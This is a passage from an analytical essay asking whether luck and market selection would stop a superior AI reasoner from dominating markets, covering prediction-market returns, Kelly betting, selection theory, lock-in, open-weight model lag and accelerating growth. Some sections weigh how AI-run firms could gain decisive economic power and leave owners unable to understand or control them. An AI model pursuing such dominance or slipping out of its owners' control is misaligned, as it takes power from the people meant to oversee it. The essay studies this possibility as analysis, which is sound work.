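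Someone with no skill could also turn $35 into $1.9 million. In a fair market without fees, a bold bettor has about a one in 54,000 chance of doing so. If 100,000 people tried, about two would succeed, and they would be much more likely than the others to start a forecasting company and talk about it at a conference. Because of this survivorship bias, a success story is weak evidence of skill unless we know how many people tried. Preseen's contest results are better evidence. Its bot came first of 164 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in fall 2025 and third of 1,283 in another the next spring. These results make pure luck less likely, though they don't show how much of the $1.9 million came from skill.

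The stock-market claim seems to refer to a portfolio that exists only on paper. In August 2025 FutureSearch forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The portfolio bought the shares that looked cheapest in each industry and bet against those that looked most expensive. By May 2026 FutureSearch reported an annualized lead of 21 per cent after adjusting for market movements, and a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. The Sharpe ratio divides an investment's return by its volatility, much as the information ratio does for returns above a benchmark.

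Later figures from FutureSearch are more modest, with no Sharpe ratio listed for the portfolio above 1.74, compared with 1.51 for the S&P 500. A portfolio with a true ratio of zero would still have about a one in 24 chance of reaching 1.74 over a single year. FutureSearch's calculation also leaves out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them. Most importantly, the trades were made only on paper, so they did not move prices.

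Most people who trade on prediction markets lose money. More than 70 per cent of Kalshi's traders lost money over six months, according to The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026). CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that the top 1 per cent of Polymarket accounts took 91 per cent of the profits from bets on the American midterm elections. This could reflect skill, but it could also arise if a few accounts made much larger bets than the rest.

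The amounts suggest that a superior forecaster could earn little there. The top 1 per cent made about $23 million, so all the winning accounts together made about $25 million. If the founder's $1.9 million had kept growing at its earlier pace, it would have reached about $100 billion in another seven months.

### What stops the growth

Large trades move prices against the trader. Suppose a trader has an edge of two cents on each dollar for very small trades, but the average cost rises by one cent per dollar for every million dollars traded. If e is the edge on small trades, k the rise in cost and S the amount traded, the profit is

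S × (e − kS)

which is largest when S = e / 2k. The trader does best by trading $1 million for a profit of $10,000. At $2 million the profit disappears. Someone with a billion dollars can earn no more from this opportunity than someone with a million, so Kelly's exponential growth stops.

A better reasoner can still earn more. The largest possible profit from an edge e is e² / 4k, so a trader with ten times the edge could trade ten times as much and earn 100 times the profit. The cap on Medallion limits what Renaissance can do with its edge, but a better reasoner with a larger edge might have a much higher cap.

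If a trader beats the market by $1 billion, other investors together must do worse than the market by $1 billion. Poor forecasters may run out of money or stop trading, and other traders may have information that the superior reasoner lacks. FutureSearch avoids Kalshi's markets in sports and cryptocurrency, and those where insiders may be trading, because it worries that it would be at a disadvantage there. Avoiding these markets protects its advantage but reduces the number of bets it can make.

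In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect all information when information is costly. If they did, nobody could profit from collecting it, so nobody would, and prices would stop reflecting it. Some profit therefore has to remain for people who do the research. But as more people do it, the profit should fall until it just covers the cost. This limits ordinary researchers more than it limits a superior reasoner, which might do the same research for a hundredth of the cost and keep the difference.

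*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) extends the argument to traders with limited computing power. As in Kelly's theory, how much a trader learns about the outcome limits how fast their money can grow. What a trader can learn depends on computing power as well as data, so a price movement that looks like noise to one trader may contain a usable pattern for another. The pattern loses its value once rivals have enough computing power to find it too, and they may all spend more on computers just to keep up with one another. The theory doesn't give figures for how fast this happens in real markets, but rivals are getting better tools. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting its customers use AI agents to trade on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Those customers might compete the profits away or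 lose money themselves.

### Small differences and large wins

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers an objection similar to the argument from luck. The objection is that many problems become so much harder as they grow that a far more intelligent system could solve only slightly larger ones, and so would have only slightly more effect on the world. Branwen replies that a slight advantage often brings a disproportionate reward. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. Shipping profits are only a few per cent of revenue, so a company that cuts another 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its planning gains a major advantage. If its margin rises from 3 to 5 per cent, its profit rises by two-thirds.

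Repetition can increase an advantage. Based on 2016 ratings, the best chess program should score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. Branwen treats that figure as the program's chance of winning each game and calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

The chess example depends on the program already having a large advantage. A player who wins 51 per cent of games would win only about 52 per cent of five-game matches. Branwen also says that an edge of 1 per cent a year in the stock market is worth a billionaire's fortune, which is true for someone who manages $100 billion. But an investor who earns 6 per cent a year would need 73 years to become twice as rich as one who started with the same amount and earned 5 per cent. Branwen is right that small advantages can have large effects, but the size of the effect depends on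 how often the advantage applies and, in investing, how much money it applies to.

### Founders make few bets

A founder makes perhaps ten decisions that determine what happens to the company, such as what to build and whom to hire first. A founder who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of getting most of them right, meaning at least six. A founder who guesses, and is right half the time, has a 38 per cent chance. The better founder has a real advantage, but over 10,000 decisions the same skill would make getting most of them right nearly certain. The decisions also depend on each other, since an excellent sales team is little use if nobody wants the product.

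Founders cannot follow Kelly's rule either, because they usually have to put most of their time and money into one company. Under the rule, even a large edge on long shots makes money grow slowly. For example, a startup might return 100 times the money invested if it succeeds. Other investors think its chance of success is 1 per cent, but a superior reasoner knows it is 2 per cent. On average the investment doubles the money, so the edge is 50 times that of the gambler who wins 51 per cent of even-money bets. Yet the best stake is only about 1 per cent of the investor's money. Staking that share on one such opportunity after another, the investor would need about 177 of them to double the money, while a gambler who wins 55 per cent of even-money bets would need only 138 bets.

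An investor who backs 200 startups can benefit more reliably from a small advantage than someone who founds one. An AI system might go further by running hundreds of companies at once, with a copy of itself in charge of each. But the copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so their companies would not be fully independent bets.

### Businesses that resemble trading

Many ordinary businesses make enough decisions for a small edge to become a reliable profit. A car insurer sets prices for millions of drivers, a bank decides which customers can have credit cards, and an online shop chooses which products to show each visitor. They can find out fairly soon whether their methods work, and no single mistake does much damage. Even so, the outcomes of such decisions aren't always independent. Most car accidents are largely unrelated, but one hurricane can damage half the houses that a coastal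 insurer covers.

Building a chip factory or spending ten years developing a drug is much more like founding a company. Large companies usually make both frequent small decisions and rare large ones. A supermarket chain adjusts thousands of prices every week, and once a decade it might decide whether to expand into another country. A superior reasoner would have a steady advantage in pricing, but it could still lose most of those gains if it chose the wrong country.

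Some of these businesses can grow much further than Medallion did before their edge shrinks. When a trader buys a cheap share, the price rises and part of the opportunity is gone. A delivery company that finds shorter routes doesn't use them up, and may find better ones as it carries more parcels. It can keep expanding until it runs out of parcels or its rivals learn the same methods. Its better planning doesn't have to make anyone worse off, since it can share the savings with its customers. Premise 3 is weakest for companies that make many similar decisions and produce something, because the limits on trading profits only partly apply to them.

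To grow beyond one market, a company needs an edge in the next one too. Polakow and Gebbie's objection that each new kind of bet takes new skill applies fully to a human firm that moves from parcels to insurance. An AI system that could learn a new industry in a week would be less limited by the need for new skill, but it would still need the industry's data, licences and customers.

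## Whether competition rewards the better reasoner

A bettor who wins 51 per cent of even-money bets profits at the same rate no matter how good other bettors are, but a company's profit depends on its rivals and on whether the worse ones shrink or disappear. Premise 3 of the argument from luck therefore depends on market selection being weak, because if competition reliably moved money from worse reasoners to better ones, even a small edge might lead to dominance.

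### Success without skill

Armen Alchian argues in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that managers cannot really maximise profit, because each choice could lead to many different profits and nobody knows which will result. But firms still survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise them for their foresight.

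Alchian points out that a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors to profit, just as a runner can win a slow race. This helps a superior reasoner, because it can profit without foreseeing much. But he also thought that greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" than to careful people who collect facts.

Luck can also last a long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a company's survival for a century is poor evidence of good management unless we know how many companies started and what risks they took.

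Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists can assume that surviving firms maximise profit. He reasoned that firms that happen to act as if they were maximising profit will prosper and expand, while the others will shrink. He compared the successful firms to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls, since otherwise he would not be an expert.

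If Friedman was right, strong selection would support premise 2 of the argument from luck, because the surviving firms would already be close to the best possible performance. But it would undermine premise 3, because a newcomer who was even slightly better would eventually take over. Alchian's version leaves more room for improvement, since competition can only select from what firms have actually tried.

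### Where money goes in an ideal market

Half a century later, economists proved that selection works in markets that meet certain conditions. Markets must be *complete*, meaning people can bet on any event that matters to them, and traders must be equally patient, so that none of them gains simply by saving more. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed for one type of economy that, under these conditions, if some traders predict correctly, only those traders survive in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a much wider class of economies with complete markets.

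Their earlier result, from 1992, explains why saving and betting rules matter. If everyone saves at the same rate, all the wealth eventually goes to traders who maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's gambler does. If nobody follows that rule, the richest traders may not be the best forecasters.

Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on an event with a true chance of 60 per cent. Anna believes the chance is 60 per cent and Ben believes it is 55. Each follows the logarithmic rule, which means splitting all of their savings between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs. When the event happens, Anna's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.60/0.55, a rise of about 9 per cent. When it does not, the ratio is multiplied by 0.40/0.45, a fall of about 11 per cent. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

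0.6 × ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.0051

per bet. A tenfold gap is a rise of ln 10, or 2.3, so it takes about 450 bets on average. If they started with equal wealth, Ben still has about a 13 per cent chance of being ahead at that point. Getting his chance down to 1 per cent takes about 2,100 bets.

The price of a bet in this market is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 57.5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar and moves towards 60 as Anna gets richer. But Blume and Easley (2008) explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that the price in such a market ends up only as accurate as the best trader's belief. If nobody puts the probability at 60 per cent, the trader whose belief is closest ends up with the money, and the price stays wrong.

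Exact ties are possible too. Someone who overestimates the chance, putting it at about 64.87 per cent, can make a mistake exactly as costly as Ben's. If the two traded with each other, neither would win for good. Each would hold nearly all the money at some times and almost none at others, depending on recent luck.

Anna is only slightly better than Ben, but a superior reasoner might be able to tell when the chance is higher or lower. Suppose the chance is 90 per cent on half of the occasions and 30 per cent on the rest, and the superior reasoner knows which is which, while its rival knows only the average of 60 per cent. The logarithm of the wealth ratio then grows by about 0.205 per bet, so a tenfold gap opens after about 11 bets. A superior reasoner that began with a millionth of its rival's wealth would catch up after about 67 bets, compared with about 2,700 for Anna.

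If real competition worked like this, premise 3 would be false. The rival in this example is perfectly calibrated, but good calibration does not protect competitors from someone who can see differences they miss.

But more elaborate reasoning is not always an advantage. Suppose two traders start out unsure of the odds and learn from results, and both consider a range of possibilities that includes the truth. According to Blume and Easley's survey, the trader with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learns faster and eventually takes all the wealth. With one extra quantity to estimate, the other trader falls behind slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of bets. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that a simple rule can beat elaborate analysis. The simple rule has this advantage only if it is right. A rule that leaves out something real, like the one that always answers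 60 per cent, falls behind much faster.

### How a better reasoner can lose

Small differences in saving can outweigh differences in accuracy. Blume and Easley combine the two in a *survival index*:

survival index = ln(share of wealth saved) − distance of beliefs from the truth

In the example, the distance is zero for Anna and 0.0051 for Ben. For traders who follow the logarithmic rule, the share saved measures patience. If Anna spends 5 per cent of her wealth between bets and Ben spends 4 per cent, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.046. Ben now wins in the long run, and is typically ten times as rich as Anna after about 430 bets. Medallion resembles an extreme version of Anna. Its forecasts may be better than anyone else's, but it does not take over the market because it pays out its profits.

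Incomplete markets are a bigger problem for a superior reasoner in business. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two people buy the same asset from a third. One knows that it will double their money, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return. No other asset exists, so the accurate buyer cannot bet against the optimist. The two start with equal wealth, but nine periods later the accurate buyer has only 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth.

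Blume and Easley chose the numbers to produce this result, and they call the example contrived. If the accurate buyer could buy something that paid out only when the optimist was wrong, the optimist would go broke. But most business competition happens without such bets. A restaurant owner who knows that a rival's new chain will fail usually can't buy a contract that pays out when it does. The owner has to open better restaurants, which takes staff, premises and years of work. Meanwhile, the rival may put all their money into expansion and take the best sites.

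Overconfidence may help in another way. In two papers from 1990 and 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann studied "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs. Noise traders who underestimate risk put more money into risky assets and can earn a higher average return than traders with accurate beliefs. Most of them may do badly, but De Long and his colleagues argued that a lucky few could get rich fast enough for the group's share of wealth to grow.

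Blume and Easley reply that survival depends on the average logarithm of wealth, and that nearly everyone can be ruined even when the average return is high. They also show that the argument about the group works only if the number of noise traders is infinite. The reckless gamblers from the discussion of Kelly's rule, who win 51 per cent of their bets but stake 10 per cent of their money each time, illustrate this. Of a million such gamblers, about 160,000 would be ahead after 1,000 bets, about 1,300 after 10,000, and almost certainly none after 100,000.

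Blume and Easley are right about the long run, at least in complete markets. But few companies last long enough to make 10,000 large, independent bets, so for most of the time that matters in business, some overconfident competitors will still be rich.

A better reasoner can also fall behind by being right about a rare event. In the model in *Does the Market Anticipate?* (2026), traders who bet on a change lose money and influence during calm periods to those who assume that nothing will change. As a result, market prices can fail to reflect a risk that many people know about. Suppose two insurers bet as Anna and Ben do, and the true chance of a serious flood is 2 per cent a year. One insurer estimates the chance correctly, and the other puts it at 0.1 per cent. There is a two-in-three chance of no flood in 20 years, in which case the accurate insurer ends up with about a third less money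 than its rival. The first flood would multiply its wealth relative to its rival's by 20, provided its investors had not already left.

Finally, better reasoning can cost more than it earns. Mailath and Sandroni's *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (2000) examines traders who gather information in different ways. According to Blume and Easley's summary, better-informed traders drive out the others under some conditions, but the result also depends on how much noise there is in the economy. In a later model by Emanuela Sciubba, where traders have to pay for information, uninformed traders survive. The AI-run shop in San Francisco had a severe case of this problem, because its AI cost almost as much as the shop took in sales.

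### How slowly wealth moves between investors

Even when selection favours accurate traders, it may take a very long time. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. If they are otherwise alike, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose their wealth, but Yan found this process "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. If their preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is badly and persistently wrong can come to dominate the market.

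*Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, by Easley and Yang, studies investors who hold accurate beliefs but dislike losses so much that they avoid shares. After 100 years, these investors still had, on average, more than half of their original share of the wealth. They stopped affecting share prices much sooner, because they had stopped buying shares. A 2 per cent difference in patience was enough to let them dominate instead.

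This is good evidence that selection among human investors is weak. It is weaker evidence about a superior reasoner, because the investors in these models differ only modestly and effectively make one large bet on the economy. Anna's slow progress against Ben would also have been a poor guide to the performance of the trader who could tell good occasions from bad ones.

Large numbers of competitors also slow selection down. *Market Selection in Large Economies*, a draft paper by Massari (2014), models a market with infinitely many traders who together hold every possible belief about the odds. Whatever happens, some traders' beliefs will fit the results as well as the truth does. If these traders are also willing enough to take risks, they save more than the skilled traders because they expect large profits, and as a group they can drive the skilled traders out. Nobody can predict which of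 them will survive. Prices still end up accurate, so the market as a whole does well even though its winners were lucky.

No real market has infinitely many traders, and in a finite market the best trader wins eventually. Massari defends the infinite model as a good approximation when too little time has passed to tell similar strategies apart. That seems to describe many business markets, but a superior reasoner's strategy might not be similar to anyone else's.

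### Which firms survive

Companies, unlike traders, compete by making and selling things. In the simplest theory, more profitable firms have more earnings to reinvest, so they grow faster and take over the market. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson built models in which this happens, but they assumed fixed prices and gave every firm the same technology.

When prices can change, theory gives less reason to expect competition to reward the better reasoner. In the model of Blume and Easley (2002), *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, prices affect which firms are most profitable, and the growth of firms affects prices. The industry may never stabilize, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

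Maximising profit can even lead to bankruptcy. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise their expected dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it, though this can take a long time. If each year has a one-in-five chance of being bad, and one good year is enough to rebuild the firm's reserves, a firm that runs out of reserves in the fifth bad year in a row would survive for almost 4,000 years on average.

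A 2008 study of American factories by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson suggests that efficiency helps firms survive, but that strong demand for their products matters more. The factories made simple products such as concrete, bread, coffee and ice. Most earlier researchers had measured productivity by the value of a factory's sales, which makes a factory look efficient if it can charge high prices. Foster and her colleagues also had data on physical quantities, so they could separate efficiency from demand.

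The same three economists later found that new factories were about as efficient as old ones but had far fewer customers, and that this gap took many years to close. A superior reasoner that made cheaper concrete from its first day might therefore grow slowly while builders kept ordering from suppliers they knew. Some of the older factories' advantage in demand is probably luck, such as a good location, but some comes from relationships that a newcomer could build.

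Inefficient factories also survive in large numbers. Syverson found in 2004 that, within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If selection were fast, the worse factories would have closed or caught up. This doesn't fit well with Friedman's picture, in which all surviving firms behave as if they were maximising profit. The gap also suggests that many firms have a lot of room to improve, which counts against premise 2.

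### Why the biggest winners may not be the best

Success is an especially misleading guide to skill at the very top. In a 2012 paper, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that when some competitors' results depend much more on luck than others' do, the most successful can be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. Moderate success then indicates skill, while extreme success mainly indicates that someone took big risks or had early luck that led to further success.

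A betting example shows how strong the effect can be. A million skilled, careful bettors win 55 per cent of their even-money bets and stake 2 per cent of their money each time. Another million have no skill, win half of their bets and stake 10 per cent.

| After 1,000 bets | Skilled and careful | Unskilled and reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Typical result | 6 times the starting money | less than 1% of the starting money |
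| Ahead | 99.8% | 5% |
| At least 100 times richer | three or four people | about 1,300 people |

Almost all the skilled bettors make money, and almost all the reckless ones are ruined. Yet nearly everyone who becomes 100 times richer is unskilled. Someone who studied only the richest people in this group would conclude that skill hardly matters and that boldness brings success.

Some famous founders were lucky, but skill may still matter a great deal for everyone else, so the founders' luck does not show that skill has little value. A superior reasoner that managed its risks well might also rarely produce the most spectacular success of any single year. If it competed with thousands of reckless rivals for one prize, such as control of a new market, one of those rivals might well win it first.

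### Selection against imitation

How fast a better reasoner would pull ahead depends mostly on how much better it is and how often it makes decisions. The table shows the average time it would take, in the two ideal markets described earlier, for the better trader's wealth to grow tenfold relative to its rival's.

| One independent decision every | Slightly better (60% against 55%) | Much better (can tell occasions apart) |
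|---|---|---|
| Year | 450 years | 11 years |
| Month | 38 years | 11 months |
| Day | 15 months | 11 days |

These times are optimistic. A real company would usually risk only part of its wealth on each decision, so it might wait several times as long. The times also assume that the rival never improves. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever seemed to have worked for others. If the superior reasoner's advantage shows up only in yearly decisions, a human-led firm has 11 years to do this. It can hire the same consultants, buy a similar AI system or wait to see which products sell.

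Premise 3 is therefore fairly strong for companies that make a few large decisions in public. It is much weaker where a competitor makes many independent decisions by a method that outsiders can't see, as an insurer does when it sets prices. A rival might notice only that its most profitable customers were leaving, and it could lose most of them before it worked out why.

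## When a lead in the market becomes dominance

Premise 4 of the argument from luck is that a superior reasoner has no other way to dominate a market that avoids the limits on foresight. One problem with this premise is that in some markets nobody can predict who will win, but the winner ends up with nearly every customer and is very hard to dislodge.

### How chance can pick a monopolist

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a contest between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

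Suppose the technologies are two payment systems for shops, Red and Blue. Half of all shopkeepers consider Red worth $10 more than Blue, and the other half consider Blue worth $10 more. Each shop that joins a system makes it worth $1 more to the next shopkeeper, because more customers will carry its card. At first all the shopkeepers choose their favourite, so the lead moves back and forth at random. But once one system is ten shops ahead, its lead offsets the other group's $10 preference, and every later shop joins it (if ties go to the larger system). On average, one system reaches that lead after only 100 shops have joined.

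Even someone who knew every shopkeeper's taste could not predict whether Red or Blue would win, but could be practically certain that one would take the whole market. Arthur thinks something like this happened with typewriters. In 1873 Christopher Sholes chose the QWERTY layout to stop the typing bars from jamming, and a sewing-machine factory made about 1,000 typewriters with it. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and most other layouts disappeared. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this example in 1990, arguing that there was little good evidence that another layout was better. Arthur's model does not depend on typewriters, and he gives other examples, such as petrol cars, which gained a small lead over steam cars in America between 1896 and 1898 and never lost it.

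A better competitor has better odds in such a contest. If Red needs a lead of a shops to capture the market and Blue needs a lead of b, then

P(Red wins) = b / (a + b)

If the two systems are equally good, a and b are both 10 and Red has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If Red's designers make its system worth $5 more to everyone, a falls to 5 and b rises to 15, so Red wins 75 per cent of the time. If they make it worth $10 more, Red wins every time. Signing up five shops before Blue opens would also raise Red's chance to 75 per cent.

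Arthur deliberately excluded this last tactic by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. When companies do own them, the outcome is hard to predict, but early on it is cheap to influence. Later, small discounts achieve nothing, because each new customer widens the leader's advantage. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) points out that buyers' guesses about what other people will choose can widen that advantage further. Technology companies know that early influence matters. "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas," said Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, according to Arthur's website, *W. Brian Arthur*.

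Rivals can also give their products away early, so a superior reasoner would have to recognise sooner than they did which markets were about to tip to a single company. It would still lose some of them. But even if luck plays a large part in every market, a company with a 75 per cent chance in each of 100 separate markets can expect to take about 75 of them outright.

Many markets don't tip to a single dominant firm. Most shops accept more than one brand of payment card, for example, and Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of size stop growing early enough.

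### Slightly better and much richer

Small differences in quality can also produce very unequal results without tipping. In 1981, according to the Minneapolis Fed's summary, the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why the best performers earn so much more than the next best when most consumers would struggle to notice more than a minor difference between them. He answered that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. For example, having an operation twice doesn't make up for a bad surgeon. Recordings and broadcasts also let the best performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost.

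Software has both of these features. Suppose two programs check contracts for a mistake that would cost the customer $1,000. One catches it 99 per cent of the time and the other 98 per cent, so the better program saves each customer an extra $10 on average. Copies cost almost nothing to make. Even if the weaker program is free, the owner of the better one can charge just under $10 and win every customer. With ten million customers, that owner earns nearly $100 million and the rival earns nothing.

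This helps a superior reasoner a great deal. But the owner of the better program cannot charge much more than $10 while the free one exists, so it keeps about 1 per cent of the value the program creates. Even with a complete lead in its market, it is far from controlling the economy.

Luck can create superstars too. Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that equally talented artists could end up with very different incomes, because people enjoy following the artists their friends already know. Large incomes are therefore poor evidence of large differences in talent.

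### Advantages that need little foresight

A company can gain a lead without predicting what customers will want, most simply by making an ordinary product more cheaply. Suppose flour sells for $100 a load, and most mills can produce a load for $97. A mill that does it for $88 makes four times as much profit per load. If a good harvest abroad then pushes the price down to $92, the other mills lose $5 per load while the low-cost mill still earns $4. The fall in price is bad luck for every mill, but it may leave the low-cost mill with fewer rivals.

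Speed reduces the need for forecasts. A clothing maker that needs seven months' notice has to guess what people will wear next winter, while one that could design, sew and deliver a coat in three weeks could wait until winter and see what people are wearing.

AI workers might also work longer hours. Sytsma notes that an AI system running all week works about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour job. If it also got four times as much done each hour, it would be about 16 times as productive, the highest figure in Sytsma's simulations. That figure is a deliberately wide assumption rather than a measurement.

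The ability to copy a skilled worker may matter more than working hours. A hotel group with 500 hotels has one best manager, who can run only one of them. If that manager were an AI system, the group could put a copy in every hotel, though every copy would tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, a manufacturer that could run every factory the way it runs its best one would close whatever part of the productivity gap between its factories comes from management.

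Some inventions would obviously sell if anyone could make them. Hospitals have wanted antibiotics that work against resistant bacteria for decades, and dry countries would buy a cheaper way to take the salt out of seawater. The uncertainty is whether such inventions can be made, which laboratories can test. Luck still matters, since most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. But a company that can generate and screen thousands of candidates has more chances to succeed than a founder with one idea.

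Premise 4 is weak against all of these advantages, because none of them depends much on guessing people's tastes.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed several other limits on powerful AI in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Cells grow and machines run at their own speed, however fast an AI thinks. Some questions need data that do not exist yet. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and the need for people's consent delay many changes, and the laws of physics rule out others. Amodei nevertheless expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and thought it would get around many of the obstacles over time, for instance by designing better experiments.

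Limits like these slow progress down more than they protect rivals. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to design the molecule and eight for trials. A company that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the design in about a week, but the trials still take eight years, so the total time falls by only a fifth. But if companies patent a molecule as soon as they have designed it, the faster company files almost two years before its rival would have, and the patent may keep the rival from ever selling the drug.

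Grace objects more broadly that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and very little from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a bigger share of the technology that everyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good.

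This is a strong objection to the idea of a single AI system, slightly smarter than any person, outdoing whole industries. It is weaker against a company with 100,000 copies of such a system, since that is a workforce the size of the Manhattan Project's. Grace allows for this, and guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at working together. The number of copies that can run at once depends on the available hardware, and Grace rightly treats that as a factual question that arguments about intelligence do not settle.

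AI systems might still lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how an experienced crew keeps an old paper mill running. They also need people's permission to own property, sign contracts or hold a licence. Grace expects them to sell their work, as most households do, instead of building up a private stock of technology. That seems likely for most work, but secrecy is sometimes more profitable. Renaissance Technologies, for example, does not sell the methods behind its Medallion fund.

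### How soon rivals catch up

A lead is decisive only if it lasts. When the lead comes from AI, rivals can try to get the same AI, as Barak and Edelman's human-led firm does. They can buy it from the developer or use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with the best closed models, which companies sell without releasing the weights. He measured each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind when they came out, so the short lag is not new.

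Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how the model would perform in a business.

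The follower may also pay less. At its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). For a hotel or a furniture maker, an AI manager that is a few months out of date but half the price might well be the better choice.

A short lead could be enough for some companies, particularly if the leader keeps renewing it. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A trading firm could earn a lot by being three months ahead every year. Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release anything. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own businesses, rivals could not buy it, and the lag between released models would be a poor measure of how far behind they were.

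Having equally good models doesn't make two companies equal either. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling an earlier version of its Kimi model because it had run short of computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Releasing the weights was one way around the shortage, since other companies could then run the model on their own computers. Sytsma argues that closing a gap in capability does not close the gap in how widely people use a system or in the computers available to run it. Data from users could add to the leader's advantage. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback.

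Governments can also limit a lead, but competition law is slow and does not ban a lead in itself. In the United States a company may legally win a monopoly by having a better product, but it may not win or keep one by shutting rivals out. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled against the company in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but let it keep its browser, Chrome. The case took almost five years to reach that order, which is a long time in a market where the best product may be out of date in three months. A government that feared for its own power could act much faster than a court, by seizing computers or banning a service.

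Even if an AI-run company became dominant, the AI might gain little from it. Grace expects the profits to go to the people who own the system, because an AI system does not need wages to make it work. Who gets the profits makes no difference to the defeated rivals, but it does affect who holds power afterwards. Even so, owning a company does not guarantee control of it. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, who know far more about the business. If AI managers made thousands of decisions an hour, the owners might keep collecting dividends without understanding how the company earned them.

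### Outgrowing everyone else

The strongest case for dominance through growth that puts numbers on it is Tom Davidson's analysis for Forethought. National economies have typically doubled about every 30 years. If all of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. But AI that could do all cognitive and physical work would let a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. Growth might then speed up as the economy got bigger. (Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to cause a large acceleration.) His illustration uses the equation

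Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and each grows at a rate proportional to its own output, initially 3 per cent a year for the larger and 2 per cent for the smaller. The larger has 86 per cent of world output after 30 years and 98 per cent after 33. Four months later the equation makes its output infinite, so the equation must fail before then. The example still shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming without any fighting or foresight about customers.

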